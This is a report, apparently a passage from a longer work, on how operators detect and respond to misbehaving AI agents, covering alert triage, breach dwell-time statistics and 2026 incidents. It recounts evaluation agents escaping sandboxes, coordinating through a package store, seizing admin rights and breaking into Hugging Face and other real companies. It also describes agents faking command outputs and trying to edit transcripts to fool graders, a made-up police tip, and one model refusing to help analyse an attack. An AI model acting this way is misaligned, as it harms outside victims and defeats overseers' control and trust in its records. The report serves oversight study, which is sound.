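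Anthropic uses AI to triage alerts about its own agents. The second stage of its pipeline drops 95 percent of the flags from one monitor, and researchers then review about 50 runs a week by hand. When the company tested this stage by mixing transcripts of five simulated attacks into a day's traffic, it kept four. Five transcripts are too few to estimate recall with any confidence. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, so the result may no longer apply.

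Alerts can instead go to the person who gave the agent its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and prompt the user to take a closer look. If the alarm is false, the user lets the agent continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

This works well for benign triggers, because the user already has the context that an analyst would have to look for. The sales manager would know immediately that nobody had asked for phone numbers. But the pause is only quick if the user is available, and a user who is waiting for the work has a reason to click "continue" without reading carefully.

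## How long breaches go unnoticed

If a user clicks "continue" without reading, or no monitor raises an alert, misbehavior can go on until someone finds it another way. The agent incidents of 2026 went undiscovered for anywhere from three days to at least six months, and there are too few to give a typical figure. Statistics on ordinary data breaches are much better, but the two best-known figures, 14 days and 247 days, differ by a factor of almost 18.

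### The latest figures

The lower figure comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median dwell time (the time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery) at 14 days for investigations during 2025. The median was 11 days in 2024 and 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

The higher figure, 247 days, is a mean from IBM's annual report on the cost of breaches. It consists of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's article on the report, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the total rose 2.5 percent in this edition after falling for five years.

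Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on far more cases, with over 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors. Its key findings don't include how long breaches took to discover, but the report helps identify which breaches tend to go unnoticed.

Mandiant also records how its clients first learned that something was wrong:

| Who noticed or told the victim | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 |
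|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own organization | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

The share of breaches that victims discovered themselves also rose in IBM's data, from 33 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025, according to SDG, a security vendor.

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time was nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it, according to an article on longform.social. This difference doesn't show how much sooner a company would find its breaches if it spent more on monitoring. Outsiders usually get the chance to report a breach only after the victim's own monitoring has missed it for a while, so the breaches they report will tend to be older and better hidden.

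### Why 14 days and 247 days can both be right

If seven companies discover breaches after 1, 3, 9, 14, 30, 122 and 393 days, the median is the middle value, 14 days. The mean is 572 ÷ 7, or about 82 days, because the two longest cases account for 515 of the 572 days. Both figures are correct, but the median better describes a typical breach.

Part of the gap also arises because IBM's 247 days include containment, the time spent stopping a breach after finding it. Without containment, IBM's figure is still 183 days, or 13 times Mandiant's median.

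The two reports also study different companies in different ways. Mandiant counts targeted attacks that its own staff investigated, so it can date many of them from evidence on the victims' machines. IBM's report draws on a survey of 602 organizations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). Survey answers presumably rely more on people's estimates of when a breach began. Neither sample is random, and it isn't obvious which is closer to the average company.

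Ransomware shortens dwell times even without better monitoring, because attackers who lock or steal a company's files have to reveal themselves to demand payment. If the invented breaches that lasted one and three days were ransomware, excluding them would raise the median from 14 days to 30. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, although Verizon warns that such common attacks may be overrepresented. Some of the fall from 146 days may therefore reflect a change in what attackers do, as well as better detection.

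A change in the mix of cases can also push the median up. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2024. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. So the overall median could have risen even if no company had become slower at detecting any kind of attack.

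### Breaches that nobody discovers

These figures all leave out undiscovered breaches. According to an appendix to Verizon's report, a breach enters the report's data only if the attack succeeds, somebody notices it, the case meets the report's criteria, and a contributor has access to it. Verizon says that many more breaches are still unknown even to their victims, but it doesn't estimate how many.

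This bias can make poor detection look good. If the company with the 393-day breach had never found it, six of the seven cases would remain. The median would fall from 14 to 11.5 days and the mean from 82 to 30, although detection would have been worse. A company that starts searching its old records may also find several breaches from the year before, which would raise its average time to discovery even though its detection had improved.

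The share of breaches that victims find themselves has the same problem. Mandiant puts it at 52 percent, but if another 100 breaches never come to light for every 100 that do, victims find only 52 out of 200, or 26 percent. If the undiscovered breaches are otherwise similar to the known ones, victims' own monitoring catches at most 52 percent, including cases it caught months late.

Missing logs can make a detected breach look shorter than it was. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers continued access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that such companies can't see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion spread. And if the oldest surviving evidence is 90 days old, an investigator who takes it as the start will conclude that an intrusion of more than a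 year lasted 90 days.

### Applying the figures to agents

The median time to discover a breach, about 14 days, is a poor estimate of how long a misbehaving agent would go unnoticed. It mostly describes outsiders who broke in, many of whom triggered an alarm or demanded money. An agent already has access and has no reason to announce what it did.

The North Korean workers are probably a closer comparison to AI agents. Their employers gave them accounts and assigned them work, and Verizon reports that some were among their companies' best-performing new recruits. Most of the activity that came to light was aimed at collecting wages, so much of what they did was ordinary work and would have looked like it. The median time to discovery was 122 days, which suggests that valid access and competent work can delay discovery for months. The comparison is still rough, because the employers eventually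 discovered a false identity, while an operator already knows which agent it is running and needs to find out what that agent did.

In Verizon's data, employees who deliberately misuse their access account for just under 4 percent of breaches. Where the motive was known, it was convenience in 60 percent of cases, as when somebody e-mails company data to a personal account to work from home. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is more like employees who do this than like a thief. The low share doesn't establish that such misuse is rare, because Verizon says these breaches are very hard to detect while they are happening. It also says that changes in its contributors' ability to detect them may explain part of the category's recent decline.

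Verizon says that employers caught numerous breaches in its dataset simply by reviewing employees' recent activity when they left. An operator could do the same when it retires an agent or switches it to a new model, and it would have better records to review than an employer does.

Mistakes, which account for nearly 9 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, are often discovered by accident. Customers search for their own names and find private data that a company has published, or security researchers come across an unprotected database. This only happens when the mistake is visible from outside the company. If the sales agent sends a colleague phone numbers they didn't ask for, the colleague may be the only person who could notice, and may not report it if the numbers are useful.

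Agents also differ from human criminals in speed. Human criminals are already getting faster, with the median time between one group breaking in and a second group gaining access falling from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Agents can be fast at every step. An agent that took one action every ten seconds, day and night, would take about 121,000 actions in 14 days. Many agents would finish their run within an hour, though, leaving no intruder to remove. Late detection then matters mainly because the next run may repeat the mistake. If the sales agent sends 20 summaries a day with unrequested phone numbers, it will have sent 280 after 14 days and 3,660 after 183.

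The operator's main advantage is the transcript. Mandiant describes attackers who clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can force the victim to assume the worst about what the attackers took. An operator with complete transcripts, stored where the agent can't change them, can look up which customers' numbers the agent sent and to whom, so it should be able to establish the extent of the damage much faster. Transcripts shorten the time to discovery only if somebody reads or searches them before they are deleted. If the operator kept transcripts for 180 days and discovered the problem after 183, IBM's mean, the records of the first three days would be gone.

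Data on how long agent misbehavior goes unnoticed will also look too favorable for some years because agents are new. If a company began using an agent six months ago, its average time to discovery can't exceed six months, however poor its monitoring is, because any misbehavior that takes longer to find hasn't been discovered yet.

### When late discovery still helps

Whether 14 days is fast enough depends on when the harm happens. In the three invented cases below, an agent does something wrong on day 0.

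- **A destructive command.** The agent deletes an archive of old contracts in four seconds. The company keeps backups for 60 days.
- **A slow data leak.** The agent sends 200 customer records a day to an outside service that shouldn't have them. The company has 40,000 customers, so the leak would be complete after 200 days.
- **A falsified report.** The agent says it has checked 400 invoices but has checked 30. The company pays all of them on day 20.

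| Case | Found after 1 day | Found after 14 days | Found after 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | Archive restored from backup | Archive restored from backup | Archive lost |
| Slow data leak | 200 records leaked | 2,800 leaked, 93% of customers spared | 36,600 leaked, 8.5% spared |
| Falsified report | Invoices checked before payment | Invoices checked before payment | Wrong invoices paid, money perhaps recoverable |

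In the first case, no realistic alert would be fast enough to prevent the deletion; only a check before the command runs could. Finding the deletion on day 14 is as good as finding it on day 1 if nobody needs the contracts in the meantime, because the backup still exists. Keeping backups for a year would help this company more than cutting its time to discovery from 14 days to one.

The leak exposes another 200 records every day, so finding it a day earlier always protects 200 records. The false report does no harm until somebody relies on it, which gives the company 20 days to check it, compared with four seconds in the first case. If the company had paid the invoices automatically on the same afternoon, it would have had only a few hours.

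These cases also show that a company needs to know how often it would discover a problem within the time limit for that problem. Suppose its discovery times resemble the seven given earlier, which range from 1 to 393 days. It would discover the deleted archive within the 60-day limit five times in seven, and the invoice problem within the 20-day limit four times in seven.

For the leak, the median would be badly misleading. A company that expected to discover the leak after 14 days would plan for the loss of 2,800 records. But the average loss over the seven cases, counting the longest as 200 days because the leak would then be complete, is

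200 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 14 + 30 + 122 + 200) ÷ 7 = 10,829 records,

almost four times as many. Two slow discoveries account for 85 percent of that loss, and they have no effect on the median, which would still be 14 days if both had taken only a month.

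## Acting on an alert: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Those calculations assume that a company acts as soon as it discovers a problem, but OpenAI did not. Between May and early July 2026, its staff or monitoring tools detected misbehaving agents three times, and agents still went on to break into Hugging Face.

The agents ran in a research environment where OpenAI trains and tests models. Most were supposed to have no direct internet access. They got software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside the environment. In ExploitGym, the test at the center of the incident, an agent must find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198.

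### Three signals before the attack

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board. This report classes the first posts as subtle misbehavior. Every post was a stored file, so OpenAI had a record from the first day. But the agents wrote the files with credentials OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI mentions no alert about the posts.

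On May 26, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe any response.

This was probably the easiest moment to step in. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11, according to Willison, whose timeline follows OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. That model later drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while the message board and the internet access were available. Closing both in May might have kept the model from learning to use them.

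On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The port-sweep alert came the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days.

The agents lost their access because their activity overloaded Artifactory, which became unavailable late on July 4. A second alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorized administrator account and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. OpenAI took the system offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6 (all times are in UTC). According to Willison's timeline, the clean-up also deleted the agents' messages.

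OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had built a new message board out of folder names.

### From the attack to the stop

Between July 11 and 13, agents looking for answers to their test tasks used leaked credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems. They first obtained internal data at 04:38 on July 11. They went on to download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports no alert of its own during those three days.

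Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, at 12:03, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. The agents carried on while staff investigated:

- At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool.
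- At 15:59, they took control of the server underneath Artifactory.
- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

The new administrator account lasted until 00:55 the next morning. On July 20, responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. This discovery led to the exchange in which OpenAI learned of its role. Besides the revoked credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had come across two other matches, the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. Both companies had kept records detailed enough to compare. Without those records, they might have kept investigating two separate incidents.

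Stopping all the workloads took even longer. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all workloads using the model family responsible for the incident were shut down, but on July 29 it found one more version running and shut that down too.

The table gives the time from each signal to the first step OpenAI reports that interfered with what the agents were doing.

| Signal | First step that interfered with the agents | Delay |
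|---|---|---|
| May 12: first message on the board | July 5: Artifactory taken offline | 54 days |
| About May 26: a team sees the board and the internet access | July 5: the same step | About 40 days |
| June 27: port-sweep alert | July 5: the same step | 8 days |
| July 5: alert after the outage | July 5: the same step | Less than a day |
| July 16: Hugging Face's disclosure | July 19: ExploitGym runs stopped, because of a separate alert | 3 days |
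| July 19, 12:03: alert about account activity | July 19, 17:37: ExploitGym runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The two shortest delays followed alerts that came with obvious damage or an obvious intruder. The delay after July 5 also makes the response look more effective than it was, because the fix kept the agents off the internet for less than two days after the rebuild. It took four days to connect Hugging Face's disclosure with OpenAI's agents.

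All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend (Saturday, June 27, and Sundays, July 5 and 19). OpenAI doesn't name weekend staffing as a cause, and three dates could be a coincidence, but a company that plans its response around office hours should consider how it would handle a weekend alert.

### How Hugging Face detected the attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security data from many sources. The system flagged the attack by linking several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

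The alert did not wake the on-call team in time. *AI Attacks Demand Breach-Path Evidence* (Ripka, 2026) reports that the system identified a coherent attack but rated it too low to page the team quickly. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a Chinese-language post about the same failure, describes signals that the tools had partly linked but that never properly reached the on-call staff. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead attributes the failure to missing correlation between signals. Hugging Face's own statement fits the low-rating explanation better. A company with missing correlation needs new rules, while one with low ratings needs to change what triggers a page.

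The last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. That was about 58 hours after the agents obtained the first internal data. This is far shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but agents work fast. By noze's daily figures, these agents took 11,569 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions on July 11 and 12, before anyone cut them off.

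Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs the events of July 9 to 13, starting before the agents reached Hugging Face. It groups the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face used language models to go through the log, rebuild the sequence of events and list the credentials involved. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

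The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help analyze the attack. According to noze, these were versions of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

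The results are good evidence in favor of logging. Hugging Face established that the agents had reached five datasets, all containing solutions to hacking tests. It found that they had read one internal database without changing it, and it used network records to rule out bulk copying of that database. It also compared its published software with stored fingerprints and found no tampering. A company without these records would have had to assume that its data had been copied or changed and its software altered, and tell its customers so.

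But part of this was luck. Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence of actions partly from logs outside its own systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the actions came from "the agent's logs on a code sandbox", a machine at another company that the agents had taken over and used as their base. An intruder who tried harder to hide might have wiped those logs or never created them.

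The logs were also hard to read because the agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent out. A plain text search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest were in the logs too, but Hugging Face recovered them only after it worked out the scrambling key. A company that had run only the plain search would have replaced a quarter of its exposed credentials and believed it had replaced them all.

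### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor carried out an outside investigation at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its scope as June 26 to July 13, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, notes in a summary of the same title that nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The team had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

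They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours of the first post on the new board, agents had worked out a cheat that produced the answer to any ExploitGym task. Many then worried that the scoring system would disqualify them for cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it.

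Some of these efforts affect how far anyone can trust a transcript. Agents found a way to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another, and more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7 percent, contain false results that agents deliberately produced this way. All the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests of the method. Agents also tried to edit the stored transcripts afterwards, but the investigators found no case of this succeeding.

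OpenAI gives a more favorable account, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent altered an entry after the system wrote it, since an unaltered log can still contain entries that were false when written.

The investigation does little to explain why OpenAI was slow to act. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI let them examine the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the events in May and the continued attack on OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its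 claims.

OpenAI could also redact their report. They took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for access. There were too many transcripts for three people to read, so they had to rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. One model in that family had carried out roughly 5 percent of the activity in the attack. In one case, the model doing the analysis described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious.

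None of this makes the findings on agent behavior wrong, and several are unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI is the only source of a detailed account of what happened among its staff between May 26 and July 19.

### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was a major failure of security operations. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach the same store, which had network access. Web browser designers, by contrast, assume that attackers will eventually escape isolation, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Horatau's account explains well how the agents got out, but not why people who had noticed them let them continue.

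OpenAI partly blames missing coverage. Its monitors of written reasoning focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research workloads. That explanation fits the eleven and a half days from 00:06 on July 8 to 12:03 on July 19, when agents had a route to the internet and OpenAI reports no alert. OpenAI later replayed the incident with its current monitors, and the results also suggest that wider coverage would have helped during that period. But missing coverage can't explain May 26 or June 27, when people had already seen what the agents were doing.

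For that earlier period, a better explanation is that different people had different parts of the evidence. One team saw the message board in May, and the responders on June 27 found it again. But according to OpenAI, on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of agents communicating with each other. If Willison's timeline is right, somebody was deleting the messages at about that time.

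As a result, OpenAI treated the problem of July 5 as a compromised server, which it was, and blocked the flaws the agents had used. People who also knew that agents in separate runs had been cooperating for weeks might have asked whether the agents would find another way to cooperate, and whether the evaluations should resume before anyone had an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognizing it can require several specialist teams.

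OpenAI also seems to have had no clear rule for when to stop. It doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons on June 27, but they are easy to imagine. ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so an alert about a port sweep by one of them looks like it has an innocent explanation. The message board and the use of Artifactory as a route into the network had no such explanation, but without a rule, an on-call employee had to weigh them against halting other people's work on a Saturday.

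A comparison by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, suggests that responders' authority to act can matter a great deal. According to a summary by Ripka, who writes for a company that sells network investigation software, CISA staged attacks on two organizations at the same time, and both had serious weaknesses. At one, staff cut off three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and the attackers lost their initial access. At the other, alerts were noisy, nobody was sure who owned the affected systems, and responders had limited authority. The attackers moved through sensitive systems there without effective opposition. The faster responders did much better despite their organization's weaknesses, but two organizations are too few to separate the effects of noisy alerts, unclear ownership and limited authority.

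OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But nobody on June 27 could have known that Hugging Face would be a target two weeks later. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, and if they had already cleared 200 strange but harmless ones, the next would have looked harmless too.

Hindsight is a weaker defense for June 27 than for May, though, because the responders had already found out themselves that agents had left the limits of the test. They didn't know where it would lead, but a stopping rule is useful precisely when people don't know that.

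Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from later runs, and OpenAI restarted its evaluations quickly even after a much more alarming discovery on July 5. Stopping it would have helped if it had led staff to find the administrator-level break-in a week earlier and to ask why the agents were cooperating.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

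OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Its monitors of written reasoning feed a new system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment.

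The new rule requires on-call staff to have evidence before they let a run continue, whereas previously they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the same limits had applied to the July 19 alert, which came from a different monitoring tool, staff would have paused the runs by 13:03 even if they had used the full hour. That is 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

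June 27 is a harder test, because the result would have depended on what "false" means. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so a strict reading would have required them to pause the run. But analysts often call a benign trigger a false positive, and a tired employee could reason that a hacking test involves scanning a network. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviors that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. With such a list, the message board alone should have been enough to require escalation.

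The rule also works only on alerts rated as severe. Hugging Face's system had linked the signals but rated the result too low, and a 30-minute limit for severe alerts would not have changed that rating. The limit also would not apply to most subtle misbehavior. For example, an unrequested column of phone numbers in an e-mail does not cross a critical security boundary.

Pausing an experiment whenever a severe alert isn't cleared within 30 minutes would cause some unnecessary pauses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team receives 20 severe alerts a week, of which one is real, and can clear 15 of the 19 false ones in time. It would pause five experiments a week, four of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasted three hours, the team would lose 12 hours of experiment time a week to false alerts, a small loss compared with the July incident. With 200 alerts a week in the same proportions,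 there would be 40 unnecessary pauses, and researchers would press for a higher threshold.

Someone also has to respond to the alert. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if no one responds within a short time, and on tools that could halt every run of a given type across the company. The version of the model that was still running on July 29 is a good reason to build the company-wide tools.

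OpenAI has not set a similar limit for restarting. Its planned protocol will specify who approves a return to normal operation, but OpenAI doesn't say what those people must establish first. On July 7, OpenAI restarted the evaluations after blocking the known flaws, and its agents regained internet access within about a day.

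## Searching stored transcripts after the fact

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own stored transcripts for anything similar, prompted by the news rather than by an alert.

Anthropic's search was a retrospective review, which means searching old records for misbehavior that nobody noticed at the time. Such a review has some advantages over a live monitor. Reviewers can take days, usually know what they are looking for, and can search again when they think of a better question.

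### How a review works

Imagine that a customer complains in October about a call to a private number, and the company wants to know how often its sales agent has put unrequested phone numbers in summaries. The review might go like this:

1. Somebody defines the behavior, for example "the agent e-mailed phone numbers that the request didn't ask for". Two people who read the same transcript should nearly always agree on whether it fits.
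2. The company scans every stored run. A text search picks out the runs in which the agent e-mailed phone numbers, and a language model compares each of those e-mails with the request.
3. People read the runs that the model flagged and discard the mistakes.
4. Somebody checks that the search covered everything, by comparing the number of transcripts with a count from another source, such as the model provider's bill. If the company paid for 61,000 runs and searched 58,500, then 2,500 transcripts are missing or stored somewhere else.

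Reviewers can often find violations by searching the agents' written reasoning. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) covers 6,743 trials in which an agent recommended a supplier without the required certificate. In 96 percent of them, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning. A search for the rule would find those cases, but also every run in which an agent mentioned the rule and obeyed it. It would miss the other 4 percent, in which the agent discussed only cost, quality or delivery. A reviewer could still find these by checking each recommended supplier against the list of certified ones, which doesn't require the reasoning.

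Agents' final reports are less dependable. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), 22 percent of reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with the rules in 84 percent of the cases where it cheated, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. Someone who read only the reports would therefore think Gemini was the more honest model.

The scanning model may also refuse to read some transcripts, as the auditor that Zhang and colleagues tested did. A refusal leaves part of a transcript unread, so the company should count refusals and pass the affected transcripts to another model or a person.

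### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

In July, Anthropic checked whether Claude had reached the internet from hacking tests that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs in which this could have happened. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in six runs. The earliest incident dated from April.

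In all three, Claude was supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.
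- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the agent then used to get further into its infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

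Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the package, so one outside check had worked, but the removal didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

The search was quick partly because it checked a fact. A connection to the public internet leaves addresses in the transcript, whatever the agent believed about them. Anthropic later tried new monitors on the same incidents. One kind reads the agent's reasoning in stored transcripts and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. Anthropic found that this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which it considers the most worrying of the three. The agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat this as true.

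People at Anthropic made a similar mistake on July 30, when the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models appeared to think they were attacking a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier view on September 9.

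The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each tool call without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to identify signs of a real system than the agent had been during its run. This suggests that other reviewers could take an easy precaution by having a model read the tool results without the agent's reasoning and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion.

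### The batch that the search missed

The AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting files for an upcoming independent investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Checking the search results against a separate list of runs could have revealed the gap in July.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task but couldn't because of a flaw in the test. It then broke into an outside organization's system, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended only when its computing budget ran out.

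Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review. Reading those at ten minutes each would have taken people about 192,000 eight-hour shifts, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

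This is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't have dozens more cases like these. But finding four incidents the staff already knew about is a weak test of a search, because they could design it with those incidents in mind. The result also covers only what they searched for.

### The false police tip

A search for unexpected internet access was unlikely to single out the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The agent that wrote it, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Every such run would contain public web addresses, so a scan for them would flag the harmless runs too. A reviewer had to read what the agent typed into the form to recognize the problem. Bot Mutiny quotes the tip, in which the agent claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the web page contained no description of the killer.

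Anthropic also judged the tip to be less severe than the four break-ins. A search for cases at least as severe as the break-ins might therefore have missed it, even if its transcript was among the 481 million.

Anthropic found the tip during an internal review on September 28, 72 days after the agent sent it. According to The Straits Times, the company shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on October 7. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, but nine days is a long time to wait after that to correct a made-up witness statement when one phone call could have done it.

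Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 together with several other kinds of behavior. For instance, Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

### How other cases came to light

AISI's incident is the main exception to this pattern of late discovery, because a network alert revealed it after three days. It also involved a much higher rate of misbehavior. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI counted ten such runs among all seven models, so the other six models accounted for one.

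| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | July 24 | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Collecting files for METR |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | An internal review |
| AISI's incident | From July 25 | July 28 | A network alert |

None of these cases came to light because a victim complained. By Mandiant's figures, companies learn of a third of ordinary breaches from outsiders. An operator of agents shouldn't count on such reports, because the people affected may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was.

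OpenAI also reviewed old transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. It later reported that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models, Fortune reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. OpenAI could have known about those sites without disclosing them, so the claim doesn't show that its review missed them.

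The broadest count comes from METR, which documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some involved agents that escaped test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The Decoder describes these behaviors but not how each incident was discovered. The count would be much more reassuring if live monitors had caught the incidents than if people had found them by chance. It is also a minimum, because it can't include Anthropic's incidents from January and April, which nobody knew about until the summer.

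### Why reading a sample is not enough

Searching every transcript can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board from the OpenAI incident. At that price, about $300 per transcript, analyzing Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have cost about $43 million. Searching for one specific sign costs far less than investigating why agents acted as they did, but a company might still prefer to read a random sample.

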